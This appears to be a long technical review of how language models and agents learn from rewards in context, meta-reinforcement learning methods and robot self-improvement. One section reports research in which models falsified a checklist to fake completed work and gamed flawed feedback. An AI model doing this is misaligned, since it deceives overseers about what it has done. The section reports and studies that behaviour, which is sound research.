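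The rewards may also partly explain the effect of position. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt made the model copy it far more often, but moving the worst attempt there made little difference, so the model was distinguishing good attempts from bad ones in some way. It could have used the rewards to do this, because the attempts kept their true rewards when they moved. Kwon and colleagues don't report a version with the best attempt last and a false reward attached, which would help show whether it did.

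In another experiment, Kwon and colleagues altered the attempts themselves. On one programming set, the average score was 0.245 with the model's normal history, 0.243 with the lines of code shuffled and 0.242 with a syntax error inserted. It fell to 0.122 when the attempts were at a different problem. They conclude that attempts help through their general form and relevance, much as Min and colleagues found with random labels. The evidence for relevance comes mostly from programming. In ScienceWorld, attempts at other tasks scored −43.0, about as well as the normal history at −42.2.

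### Ignoring rewards or being unable to use them

A model might interpret its rewards correctly but not use them, or it might be unable to use them to make better choices. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't distinguish these explanations. A first test could be to ask the model which attempt scored highest. A wrong answer would suggest that it can't keep track of the rewards. If it answered correctly but then copied a bad attempt, that would show that it has the information but isn't acting on it.

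Changing how the model receives or handles rewards can also help separate the two. Kwon and colleagues replaced the numerical rewards in ScienceWorld with four verbal ratings from "failure" to "success". Reversing the words hurt performance, whereas reversing the numbers made no clear difference. When Qwen wrote a short thought before answering the programming problems, it copied the best attempt 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without one. So the model can make more use of rewards than it does by default. Monea and colleagues also gave feedback in words, which may be one reason they found a larger effect.

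Whether a model learns from rewards also depends on the task. A capable model can often tell whether a program works by reading it, so a true score adds little and a false one contradicts what the model can see. With a bandit arm, only the rewards reveal the payout. The same was true of the game that Demircan and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B, and Llama often found the best policy. Giving a model the same record of pulls with the payouts of two arms swapped would be a stricter test than reversing scores on programs. If the model's choices didn't follow the payouts even after it had reported them correctly and reasoned about them, the problem would be a lack of ability. Researchers could then test whether training supplies that ability, as methods such as ORBIT are meant to do.

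The KAIST results may not apply to the strongest models, because the study tested only open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and small or mid-range commercial models such as GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini improved on 39 of its 60 problems when given a history of past attempts, compared with 10 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only two of the 39 were reward-sensitive. In this test, more capable models therefore benefited more from past attempts without relying more on the rewards. Nobody has repeated the test with a leading model of late 2026.

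### Written reflection

In Reflexion, a method that Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model reads the result of an attempt and writes a short note about what went wrong and what to change. The note then goes into later prompts. In the bandit, the model might write that arm 3 has given a reward only once in six pulls and that arm 5 is untried.

A model given only a score has to work out what to do differently. A reflection turns the score into an instruction, which language models are good at following. The one successful prompt in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' bandit tests worked similarly. A program summarised the history, and the model reasoned about it before choosing.

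Most of the KAIST experiments used raw attempts and rewards, so their conclusions may not extend to reflections. In a small comparison, Kwon and colleagues replaced the ten programming attempts with reflections on them. About 12% of new answers then matched an old attempt, less than with no history at all. When they included both the reflections and the attempts, the figure was 18%, well below the 30.5% for attempts with rewards. Reflections therefore reduced copying, whereas low rewards and an instruction to try something else had little effect on it.

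A model can copy less without giving better answers. In ScienceWorld, reflections did about as well as true rewards, which had done no better than random ones. In the Game of 24, Song and colleagues found that Reflexion solved 44% of the problems, fewer than independent sampling with a perfect checker. They argue that a model's advice to itself is limited by its knowledge of the task, and that invented explanations can build up over repeated attempts. In the bandit, if the model wrote after two unlucky pulls that arm 3 "always fails", that note would steer it away from what could be the best arm.

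### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) found that a flawed score in the prompt can do a lot of harm, which implies that such feedback influences models. The study combined scores with reflection and tested four OpenAI models from 2024. In one task, the model finds a checklist with unfinished items for an experiment that is already running. It gets a high reward only if it edits the checklist to make the work look complete. After a low reward, the prompt shows the model its score and asks it to reflect on how to do better.

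GPT-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of runs with repeated attempts and reflection. Extra chances alone don't explain this, because with no cases in 10,000, the true rate for one attempt is probably below 0.03%, and ten independent attempts would produce a falsified checklist in fewer than 0.3% of runs. For the other models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97% of runs.

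McKee-Reid and colleagues took these tasks, with small changes, from Denison and colleagues (2024). Only cheating could earn a high reward, because the prompt said it was too late to finish the work honestly. The results therefore show that models can find a dishonest strategy under pressure from feedback, but not how often they would choose it over an honest one that also scored well. The study also compares single attempts with repeated attempts that included both scores and reflection, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the scores. No model rewrote its own reward function, the most extreme form of cheating, without additional training.

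A flawed score is a particular risk when one model both writes the answers and judges them. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes how such a model can drift towards answers that exploit biases in its own judging, so its scores rise but the answers don't improve. Song and colleagues' Game of 24 results avoid this problem because a program checked the answers. Their creative-writing results are less reliable, since GPT-4.1 supplied the rewards and another automated judge compared the final texts.

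False feedback can also mislead a model that starts with the right answer. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 184 programming problems and swapped the expected outputs of two tests, which made both tests wrong. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate over successive turns. Claude kept getting worse, although it had steadily improved on the original problems.

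False feedback had a much clearer effect here than in the KAIST experiments. The feedback was also more specific, because a failed test gives an input and the output that the program should have produced. A model can change its program to match that output, but it can't tell from a score of 0.3 what to change. Most of the errors came from the models deciding that they had misunderstood the problem and starting to solve a different one, rather than from blatant cheating. GPT-5 often undid these changes when it next saw a correct test.

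Training changed how readily models followed false tests. After training with rewards for correct programs, Qwen3 8B made this mistake 855 times, up from 229. When Chen and colleagues added false tests to the training data, the number fell to 85. But one of the models trained this way did slightly worse on separate problems with correct tests, apparently because it had become more cautious about feedback in general.

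## Training models by reinforcement learning to adapt within a context

Language models make only weak use of the rewards in their prompts unless they have been trained to use them. Meta-reinforcement learning is meant to teach this directly by giving a model several attempts at each of many tasks and training it to maximise its total reward across those attempts. The weights change only between tasks, so during a task the model can improve only by using its memory of earlier attempts. Algorithm distillation and DPT also produce models that adapt in context, but they do so by training the model to predict recorded or labelled actions, which meta-reinforcement learning does not use.

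### Rewarding several attempts together

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, gave the method a simple form:

1. A program draws a task at random, such as a new bandit machine or a new maze.
2. The model plays several episodes of it. At each step it receives the current observation, its last action, the reward, and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended. Its memory carries over from one episode to the next.
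3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm treats all the episodes as one long run and adjusts the weights to raise the total reward.
4. The program clears the memory and draws another task.

Duan and colleagues used a recurrent network, whose memory is a list of numbers that it updates at every step. Most later systems use transformers, which can access the record of earlier steps directly.

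The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this objective implicitly rewards exploration, because what the model finds out early can raise its reward in later episodes. Suppose an episode is a single pull of the five-armed bandit, which stays the same for two episodes, and the player may first pay 0.5 to see which arm is best.

| Strategy | First episode | Second episode | Total |
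|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Pay once, in the first episode | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A model trained to maximise each episode's reward separately learns never to pay, because paying lowers that episode's reward from 0.35 to 0.25, whereas a model trained to maximise the total reward across episodes learns to pay in the first episode and remember the answer.

Researchers often express the same objective as regret, the reward lost by not knowing the task from the start. Over $T$ episodes it is

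$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = T\,J^\star - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{e=1}^{T} G^{(e)}\Big],$$

where $G^{(e)}$ is the return of episode $e$ and $J^\star$ is the average return per episode of the best policy for that task. In the example $J^\star$ is 0.75, so the regret is 0.75 for a player who never pays and 0.50 for one who pays once. The first term doesn't depend on the player, so maximising total reward and minimising regret come to the same thing.

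Training on the total reward also teaches a model when to stop exploring. With two ordinary pulls and no option to pay, the best player earns 0.40 on the second pull. A perfect DPT that samples from its beliefs earns 0.37, because it sometimes tries a less promising arm even though there is no later pull to benefit from what it learns.

Duan and colleagues found a similar difference on bandits whose arms had random payout rates. The table shows the average total reward with five arms. The Gittins index is a classical method that is optimal for endless bandits with discounted rewards.

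| Number of pulls | Random play | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |

RL² did worse on longer and larger problems. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned a total reward of 438.9, while the Gittins index earned 463.7. The researchers then trained the same network to imitate recorded choices made by the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore carry out a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning had found. So when a good learner is available to copy, imitation can earn more reward than reinforcement learning.

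RL² also learned to search mazes from camera images. In new mazes of the size used in training, its successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. It usually went back to where it had found the target, but occasionally searched for it again. Its network was trained without any recordings of people or programs exploring, so it can't have learned this behaviour by imitation.

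### Learning from its own choices

In self-delusion, a model treats its own actions as evidence about the hidden task. Meta-reinforcement learning removes the cause of this error by training the model on data it produces itself. As with the recorded learners in algorithm distillation, the model's choices depend only on chance and on what is already in its context, so only the payouts carry new information about the machine.

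Training also works against any delusion the model starts with. If the model settles on a wrong arm and plays as the expert would, it earns 0.30 per pull, and the algorithm shifts probability towards choices that earn more. This matters for language models because their pretraining text comes largely from people who knew things the model doesn't. The reasoning resembles Ortega and colleagues' argument for counterfactual teaching, except that the model learns from rewards instead of the expert's answers. It therefore isn't trained to reproduce the expert's mistakes, and it can reach 0.75, whereas counterfactual teaching levels off at 0.55.

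### AdA and AMAGO

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) applied the method on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Their agent, AdA, moves around simulated three-dimensional worlds, which it sees through first-person images. Each task has its own rules, some of them hidden. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The simulator can generate more than $10^{40}$ tasks. In training, AdA had one to six attempts at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds.

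The team tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks with up to 13 attempts. On more than 80% of them, it scored higher on its last attempt when it had more attempts. Its first attempts were as good as those of an agent trained only on single attempts, so learning to adapt had not made them worse. On 30 tasks designed by hand, AdA and human players improved at similar rates, although the human players complained of lag.

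AdA's ability to adapt depended heavily on its architecture and training tasks. A recurrent network without attention, much like the one in RL², did not adapt in these worlds. Choosing training tasks at random worked much worse than selecting ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. AdA also did better when its training tasks came from a pool of 25 billion rather than 200 million, and the larger of two models gained more from the bigger pool. The 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so success on them may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. AdA failed one hand-designed task that people could solve by using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that was extremely rare in its training.

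Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) released *AMAGO*, an open-source agent of a similar kind. It learns from both stored and new experience, and its transformer can read whole runs, up to 10,000 steps in one memory test. On a version of Key-to-Door, AMAGO adapted several thousand steps sooner than algorithm distillation. The distilled model could improve only about as fast as the learners in its data, whereas AMAGO's training rewarded it for improving sooner.

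AMAGO's results on simulated robot-arm tasks were less encouraging. Agents with longer contexts did as well in training as those with shorter contexts, but slightly worse on held-out versions of the tasks. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that long contexts may encourage overfitting when there are few training environments. *AMAGO-2* (2024) continued this work by training agents on many tasks at once. *METTA* (2026), which stores a compact summary of each episode instead of attending to the whole history, reports success rates above 50% on held-out environments from the same family of robot-arm tasks.

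### ORBIT and two unseen games

All these agents learned from scratch in simulators. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead started from a pretrained language model in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They used their method, ORBIT, to train Qwen3-8B on five games: Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a hidden habit. They then tested it on two games it had not trained on: a maze in which the player sees only the neighbouring squares, and Mastermind, in which the player guesses a secret code and learns how many digits are right and how many are in the right place.

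The model played each maze or code for three episodes, with the full record of earlier episodes in its context. Its reward was the number of successful episodes. For each training task, the program generated four runs and made the actions in the more successful runs more likely. Lin and colleagues also trained a version with ordinary reinforcement learning, which played the same games but was rewarded for single episodes. The exploration figures below are the average number of new states the model visited after failing all earlier episodes.

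| Version of Qwen3-8B | Mazes solved in episode 3 | Codes found in episode 3 | New states in episode 2 | New states in episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22% | 27% | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% | 4.69 | 1.48 |

The Mastermind result is more impressive. There are 120 possible codes and only three guesses per episode. A player who ignored the feedback, never repeated a wrong guess, and reused the correct code once they found it would succeed in only 7.5% of third episodes. ORBIT must therefore have been using the feedback, and much more effectively than the original model. Some of this skill may come from training on Wordle, which also involves using feedback on guesses to narrow down a hidden answer, but the ordinary version also trained on Wordle and got slightly worse at Mastermind.

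The exploration counts are weaker evidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for most of the increase over the original model, and ORBIT adds only about half a state in the second episode. Each version also failed on a different set of problems, so the averages aren't directly comparable.

ORBIT's success rate rose from each episode to the next in both games, while that of the ordinary version soon levelled off or fell. A model that ignored its history would have the same success rate in every episode, so ORBIT was using its history. The comparison with the ordinary version is harder to interpret, because that version had never seen a context containing several episodes and may have handled the format badly. Although nobody told ORBIT to reflect on its failures, as Lin and colleagues stress, its prompt included an instruction to use information from earlier episodes to succeed faster.

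Larger models gained more. Among versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, performance improved most with size in the third episode and only a little in the first. The 14-billion version sometimes did worse in the first episode, possibly because it was using that episode to gather information. For this comparison, however, Lin and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by its success in the third episode, which favours that episode.

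The 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on average across the two games, but newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2. The context held only 32,000 tokens, which limited the model to three episodes, and two test games are too few to show that it can adapt to games in general.

### LaMer and MAGE

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had earlier used a similar approach with written reflection. In their method, LaMer, Qwen3-4B gets up to three attempts at a task and stops once it succeeds. After a failure, it writes a note on what went wrong, which goes into its context for the next attempt. The reward for that attempt also trains the model to write the note, whereas Reflexion does not update the model's weights.

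LaMer multiplies rewards from the next attempt by a discount, usually 0.6, which determines how much exploration is worth. In the two-episode bandit, gathering information reduces reward by 0.10 in the first episode and adds 0.35 in the second, so it is worthwhile if the discount is above about 0.29. Jiang and colleagues found that 0.6 worked best for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and for WebShop, a simulated online shop, while 0.9 was better for Minesweeper, where the player must uncover hidden information.

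The table compares LaMer with the best ordinary reinforcement learning method they tried.

| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

(The abstract swaps the gains for Minesweeper and WebShop.)

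Unlike ORBIT's figures, these count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, so they can rise without learning. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, LaMer's first-attempt rates would give 81%, 83% and 97% within three attempts, all higher than its actual results. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so independent attempts would solve fewer than this. But the table can't show how much of LaMer's improvement came from learning and how much from trying something different each time. The ordinary model gained little from extra attempts, probably because it tended to repeat itself. Jiang and colleagues measured how varied the models' attempts were and found that LaMer's stayed more varied.

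What the model remembered did affect its performance. A version that kept only its notes solved 56.4% of the Sokoban puzzles, while one that kept only records of its attempts solved 34.8%. Keeping only notes also worked better than keeping both on all three tasks. However, the researchers trained each version separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notes at test time.

LaMer also did better than ordinary training on harder and unfamiliar tasks. On the hardest versions, it led by 10 percentage points in Sokoban, with more boxes, and by 5 in Minesweeper, with more mines. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the models were trained on four kinds of chore and tested on two new ones. LaMer completed 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and 50.2% of those that involved placing two objects, compared with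 36.0%. These tasks are fairly similar to the training tasks, which included heating an object and putting it somewhere. LaMer took about twice as long to train, because each attempt can start only after the previous one ends.

MAGE, from Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, changes what the reward measures. It rewards each episode for its improvement over the previous one:

$$\mathcal{R}_n = R_n - R_{n-1}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

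Without discounting, these differences add up to the reward of the final episode alone. A model trained purely on that sum would explore no matter how much reward it lost in earlier episodes. In the two-episode bandit, it would give up a reward of 5 to find the best arm, although knowing that arm can gain it at most 0.75 per pull. MAGE uses a discount factor of 0.6 between episodes, so the first episode keeps about 40% of its weight.

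MAGE also trains the model against various opponents in noughts and crosses and simplified poker. The model has to work out from earlier games how its current opponent plays. The table compares its success rates on the training tasks with those of the best ordinary reinforcement learning method, as before.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 41.4% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
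| Simplified poker | 65.6% | 59.4% | 65.6% |
| ALFWorld | 88.3% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Sokoban | 71.9% | 68.8% | 77.3% |
| WebShop | 79.7% | 70.3% | 100% |

LaMer did worse than ordinary training on three of the five tasks in this study, including two on which its developers had found it clearly better. The two studies used different settings, such as whether the model reasoned at length before acting, and LaMer's advantage evidently depends on those settings.

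Yang and colleagues count a task as solved if any of the allowed episodes succeeds, so their results have the same difficulty as LaMer's. On WebShop, MAGE rose from 66.4% in the first episode to 100% by the fifth, but five independent attempts would reach 99.6% if all the tasks were equally hard. The tests on new tasks have the same weakness, though MAGE beat ordinary training by a wide margin in some of them. It scored 96.1% on unfamiliar WebShop tasks, against 68.8% for ordinary training. After training only on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes, it solved 46.1% of puzzles with three. Against a much stronger opponent at noughts and crosses, its share of draws rose from 81.2% to 100%.

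### Learning or a fixed strategy

A model can do well on an unseen task because it learns about the task as it plays, or because a strategy it learned in training happens to suit the task. LaMer's ALFWorld results could come from either. To separate the two, researchers can test the model on a task that no fixed strategy could solve.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, built such a task from a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes. In their version, the moves up, down, left and right are called A, B, C and D, and each new environment randomly picks one of the 24 ways to assign the letters to directions. Between tasks in the same environment, the model writes itself a hint, in which it should record what the letters mean.

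Reinforcement learning over whole sequences of these tasks raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 18% to 45% when it started without a hint. On the fourth task in a sequence, its success rate rose from 28% to 76%. The trained model therefore gained 31 percentage points from experience in an environment, compared with 10 for the original. A better general strategy for crossing lakes can explain the 45%, but not the same model's further improvement by the fourth task. Chen and colleagues also report that some of this ability carried over to other kinds of environment.

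A model that clearly uses its experience may still have learned only a crude rule, such as repeating whatever succeeded and otherwise trying something else. A player following this rule, with a one in four chance on each new try, would succeed in 58% of third episodes, about the same as ORBIT's results. In the five-armed bandit, the rule earns only 0.46 per pull in the long run, because the player abandons even the best arm after a single failure. ORBIT's Mastermind games involve more than this rule, since finding the code at the reported rate requires combining clues. But Lin and colleagues' success rates don't show how much of the success came from combining clues across episodes.

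*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) provides a more precise test that separates gathering information from using it. One model plays the first few tasks in a sequence, then a second model takes over with the first one's record in its context. Comparing later rewards after different first models shows which gathers more useful information, while giving the same record to different second models shows which uses it better.

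In one environment, the model has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000, and the answer is always 137 or 793. A model that notices this can stop searching the whole range. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash could fail even with simple patterns like this. Sometimes they didn't look for a pattern, and sometimes they found one but didn't act on it reliably. Reinforcement learning over whole sequences made models better at gathering and using information, and the improvement carried over to patterns and environments they hadn't been trained on.

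How far such learning generalises depends on what the training tasks have in common. Suppose a model trains by reward on bandits in which one of the first four arms is always best. It learns never to pull the fifth, because doing so never helps. On a bandit where the fifth arm is best, it earns 0.25 per pull, less than random play, and it can't discover its mistake because it never tries that arm. Laskin and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they reversed which arms usually gave rewards and RL² did worse than the distilled model.

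Mittal and colleagues found that models trained with feedback only on whether they had succeeded adapted more reliably under new conditions than models shown the right answer after every task. A model that is always shown the answer has less need to learn how to find it.

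## Online self-improvement of generalist agents

Methods such as ORBIT train a model to learn from its context and then fix its weights. An agent can instead keep updating its weights after initial training, using experience it generates itself. For example, a robot that learned to fold shirts from human demonstrations could practise overnight.

This kind of self-improvement is a loop:

1. The agent attempts one or more tasks with its weights fixed.
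2. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores the attempts.
3. A training algorithm uses the attempts and scores to update the weights.
4. The agent tries again with the new weights.

*Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey by Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), distinguishes this loop from strict recursive self-improvement, in which the agent also improves the process that produces its improvements. To demonstrate the strict kind, researchers would have to show that the changed process leads to a better next improvement than the original would have. Few of the surveyed systems change their improvement process at all.

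### Copying successes or learning a critic

The simplest way to update the weights is filtered self-imitation. A program keeps only the agent's successful attempts and trains the agent to predict its own actions in them. On a bandit machine that the expert's copy already knows, one round raises the best arm's share of pulls from 60% to 82%, as in the earlier example of copying only successful pulls. Two more rounds raise it to 93% and then 98%, and the average reward reaches 0.74.

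This filter is crude in longer tasks because it keeps or discards whole attempts. It may discard a failed attempt at folding a shirt that contains a hundred good movements and one bad one, and keep a successful attempt that contains several clumsy ones. A critic estimates how much return to expect after each action, so it can be used to distinguish good movements from bad ones within an attempt. It can also learn from failed attempts.

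An agent can use a critic without changing its policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy proposes N actions and the agent carries out the one that the critic rates highest. If the critic rates arms by their true payout rates, choosing between two proposals from the policy that imitates the expert selects the best arm 84% of the time, and choosing among four selects it 97% of the time. The alternative is to update the policy's weights so that it produces highly rated actions by itself.

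With either method, the agent has to try a good action before it can learn to prefer it, so it has little to learn from when it rarely succeeds. If an agent succeeds at 1% of its attempts and makes 20 attempts per round, about 82% of rounds contain no success to copy. This is one reason researchers start from a policy already trained by imitation and look for rewards for partial progress.

### Predicting the steps that remain

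Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, obtain such a reward from the demonstrations themselves. They fine-tune a pretrained vision-language model to predict the demonstrator's actions and also how many time steps remain until the goal. During practice, the reward for an action is the drop in the predicted number of steps:

$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g),$$

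where $d(o,g)$ is the average prediction for observation $o$ and goal $g$. If the prediction falls from 30 steps to 27, the agent earns 3. If the robot drops the object and the prediction jumps to 45, it loses 15. The same prediction also serves as a success test, since the program ends an attempt as successful when almost no steps remain. A frozen copy of the model makes these predictions, so the judge doesn't change while the policy does.

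The predictions describe how long the demonstrators would take, but the agent can learn to be faster. Earlier rewards count for more, so a direct route earns more than a roundabout one. In a small navigation task, the demonstrator visited five unnecessary waypoints on the way to each goal, and the cloned policy copied these detours. After practice, the policy took nearly the best route, although it never received a true reward.

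Most of the robot experiments used LanguageTable, in which an arm pushes objects around a table according to written instructions.

| Task | Success after imitation | Success after practice | Amount of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks in simulation | 45% | 75% | 10% more robot time |
| Pushing blocks with real robots | 62–63% | 87–88% | About 3% more episodes |
| Pushing simulated blocks after training on real ones | 22% | 59% | About 3% more episodes |
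| Pushing a real banana | 63% | 85% | About 8 hours on two robots |

In the first of these tasks, eight times as many demonstrations raised success only from 45% to 60%, so practice was a much more efficient way to improve. It also needed less human work, since one person could watch three or four real robots, stepping in when a block fell off the table or a station had gone five minutes without being shuffled.

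Pushing a banana is the best evidence for a skill outside the imitation data. The recordings contained no bananas, which behave differently from blocks because an inaccurate push makes them spin on the spot. After practice, the robot pushed the banana in the middle or at the tips, which stopped the spinning. No demonstrator had shown this, and the robot improved by trying things and being rewarded, so it fits the fourth meaning of "beyond imitation" better than GEN-1.5's use of a dustpan. The discovery is still modest, because the robot already succeeded 63% of the time before practising with the banana, and that starting policy had already practised with blocks.

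General pretraining mattered a good deal. When Ghasemipour and colleagues used a reward model with no pretraining, practice produced little improvement in the tests with fewer demonstrations. A reward model whose vision and language parts had been pretrained separately did better, but it was still worse with 80% of the demonstrations than the fully pretrained one was with 20%. The fully pretrained reward model therefore relied on knowledge that the robot recordings alone didn't supply.

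### SIMA 2 and its self-set tasks

In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team had models choose the tasks as well as score the attempts. SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini Flash-Lite model that plays 3D video games by viewing the screen and issuing keyboard and mouse commands. The team tested self-improvement in ASKA, a Viking survival game excluded from the agent's training.

A Gemini model called the task setter watches the game and proposes tasks that the agent could probably achieve. It can also set more tasks for skills on which the agent scored badly. Another Gemini model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on the scored attempts.

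The team first ran the loop on a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire, to see how much the agent could improve at familiar tasks. SIMA 2 succeeded on less than a quarter of them at the start and on all of them after several rounds, when its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for hours. However, these scores came from the same reward model used in training, so some of the rise could come from the agent learning what that model scores highly.

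A second experiment is a better check. The agent practised on tasks from the task setter, and then people instructed it to progress through the game. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

The team also ran the loop in worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that produces interactive, photorealistic scenes from a description. The agent practised in urban scenes, mostly on navigation, and its scores rose on nearly all of those tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural scenes. This suggests that practice can carry over to scenes that look quite different, at least for navigation. The Gemini reward model again assigned the scores.

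SIMA 2 used no human recordings of ASKA for training, but people had supplied most of what it needed to begin:

- Recordings of human play made up most of its original training data by volume.
- People suggested most of the tasks for an earlier stage of reinforcement learning in other games.
- The team adjusted the reward model's instructions until its scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts.

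Without training on game actions, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. The self-improvement loop could hardly have started from either model. Imitation first taught the agent how to play games in general, and self-improvement then replaced human demonstrations in the new game.

### Learning from robot experience

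The robotics company Physical Intelligence leaves more of the judging to people. Its announcement, *π*0.6* (2025), explains that a robot trained only to copy its own behaviour would learn to repeat its mistakes. The company's solution is RECAP, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues used in *π*0.6* (2025) to train the robot model $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$.

The robot attempts a task, such as making an espresso, and a person labels the attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over when the robot makes a mistake, much as in HG-DAgger. A value function is then trained to predict how many steps remain before success, with a large penalty for failed attempts. Comparing its predictions before and after an action gives the advantage, a measure of how much the action helped.

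For example, the robot may pick up the espresso machine's coffee holder at the wrong angle and only fail later, when it tries to insert the holder. A good value function's estimate drops when the robot makes the bad grip. Filtered self-imitation would discard the whole attempt, including everything the robot did well before the bad grip.

RECAP keeps all the data, good and bad, and adds a line of text that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. The model learns to predict actions given these labels, and when deployed it always receives the positive one. Training is therefore still supervised prediction, as in Decision Transformer, but the label describes a single action rather than the total return. RECAP marks experts' corrections as positive without checking them, on the assumption that experts always correct well.

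On espresso and varied laundry, two of the hardest tasks, experience on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. Where the training data mixed the robot's own attempts with human corrections, the results don't show how much each contributed. Physical Intelligence expects demonstrations to define new behaviours, corrections to refine them, and practice to perfect them and perhaps make them better than a person's. On that view, practice mostly improves what people have already shown the robot how to do.

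Some skills are difficult to demonstrate well. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to precise movements such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw. But improving a model one task at a time takes a lot of resources, and a generalist agent should need less task-specific training. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a single general model that performs as well as models fine-tuned for particular tasks and can do some tasks that were not in its training data.

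### Practising up to 144 tasks at once

In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (November 2026), Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues tested whether practice on many tasks makes a generalist agent better at tasks it hasn't practised. They started with π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The tasks came from MolmoSpaces, a simulator in which the robot has to grasp and lift 18 kinds of household object, each in about 55 scenes.

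The researchers built training sets of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 144 tasks. The largest set combined 12 objects with 12 scenes each. They chose the tasks so that π0.5 succeeded about 30% of the time on every set, which made the larger sets more varied but no harder. Each experiment had ten rounds. In each round, the robot attempted every task 20 times with the model's weights fixed before training. The largest set therefore involved 28,800 attempts.

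They compared filtered self-imitation with two methods that use a critic. One was best-of-N sampling with 32 proposals, which left π0.5 itself unchanged. The other, OGPO, updated the policy towards actions that the critic rated highly. OGPO also copies successful attempts, which keeps training stable. The critic learned from all the attempts by temporal-difference learning, while filtered self-imitation discarded about 70% of them in the first round.

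| Method | Lead over filtered self-imitation, one training task | Lead, several training tasks | Success on unseen atomisers after 144 tasks | Success on unseen wine bottles after 144 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered self-imitation | – | – | No improvement from the extra tasks | Well below π0.5 |
| Best of 32 | 26 points | 15–21 points | 42% | 44% |
| OGPO | 53 points | 43–50 points | 58% | 12% |

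All three methods outperformed π0.5 on the tasks the agents practised. Agents that practised a single task did slightly better on it than agents that practised many. On practised tasks, the only advantage of combining them was that training took fewer updates, with 16 tasks together needing about a third as many as 16 separate runs for a similar result.

The benefit of variety appeared on tasks the robot hadn't practised. After practice on one task, all the methods gained at most a little in new scenes and did worse than π0.5 on new objects. As the number of tasks grew, the critic-based methods' success rates rose by up to 58 percentage points in unseen scenes, from about 30%, and by up to 39 points on unseen objects. Filtered self-imitation gained much less, and of the six unseen objects it improved substantially only on bowls.

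### What carries over to new tasks

Training on more objects helped more than training on more scenes. When Korniak and colleagues trained OGPO on one object in as many as 16 scenes, it hardly did better than π0.5 on other objects. Training it on eight objects, each in one scene, improved its performance on both new objects and new scenes. A new scene mostly changes what the robot sees, whereas a new object can require a different grip.

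The gains also depended on how similar the training objects were to the test objects. OGPO got much better at picking up forks and knives once its training tasks included spatulas, which need a similar grip. Best-of-32 improved from 24% to 44% on wine bottles when the training set grew from 64 to 144 tasks, which added soap dispensers and salt shakers. The critic evidently learned something about gripping upright containers that also applied to bottles.

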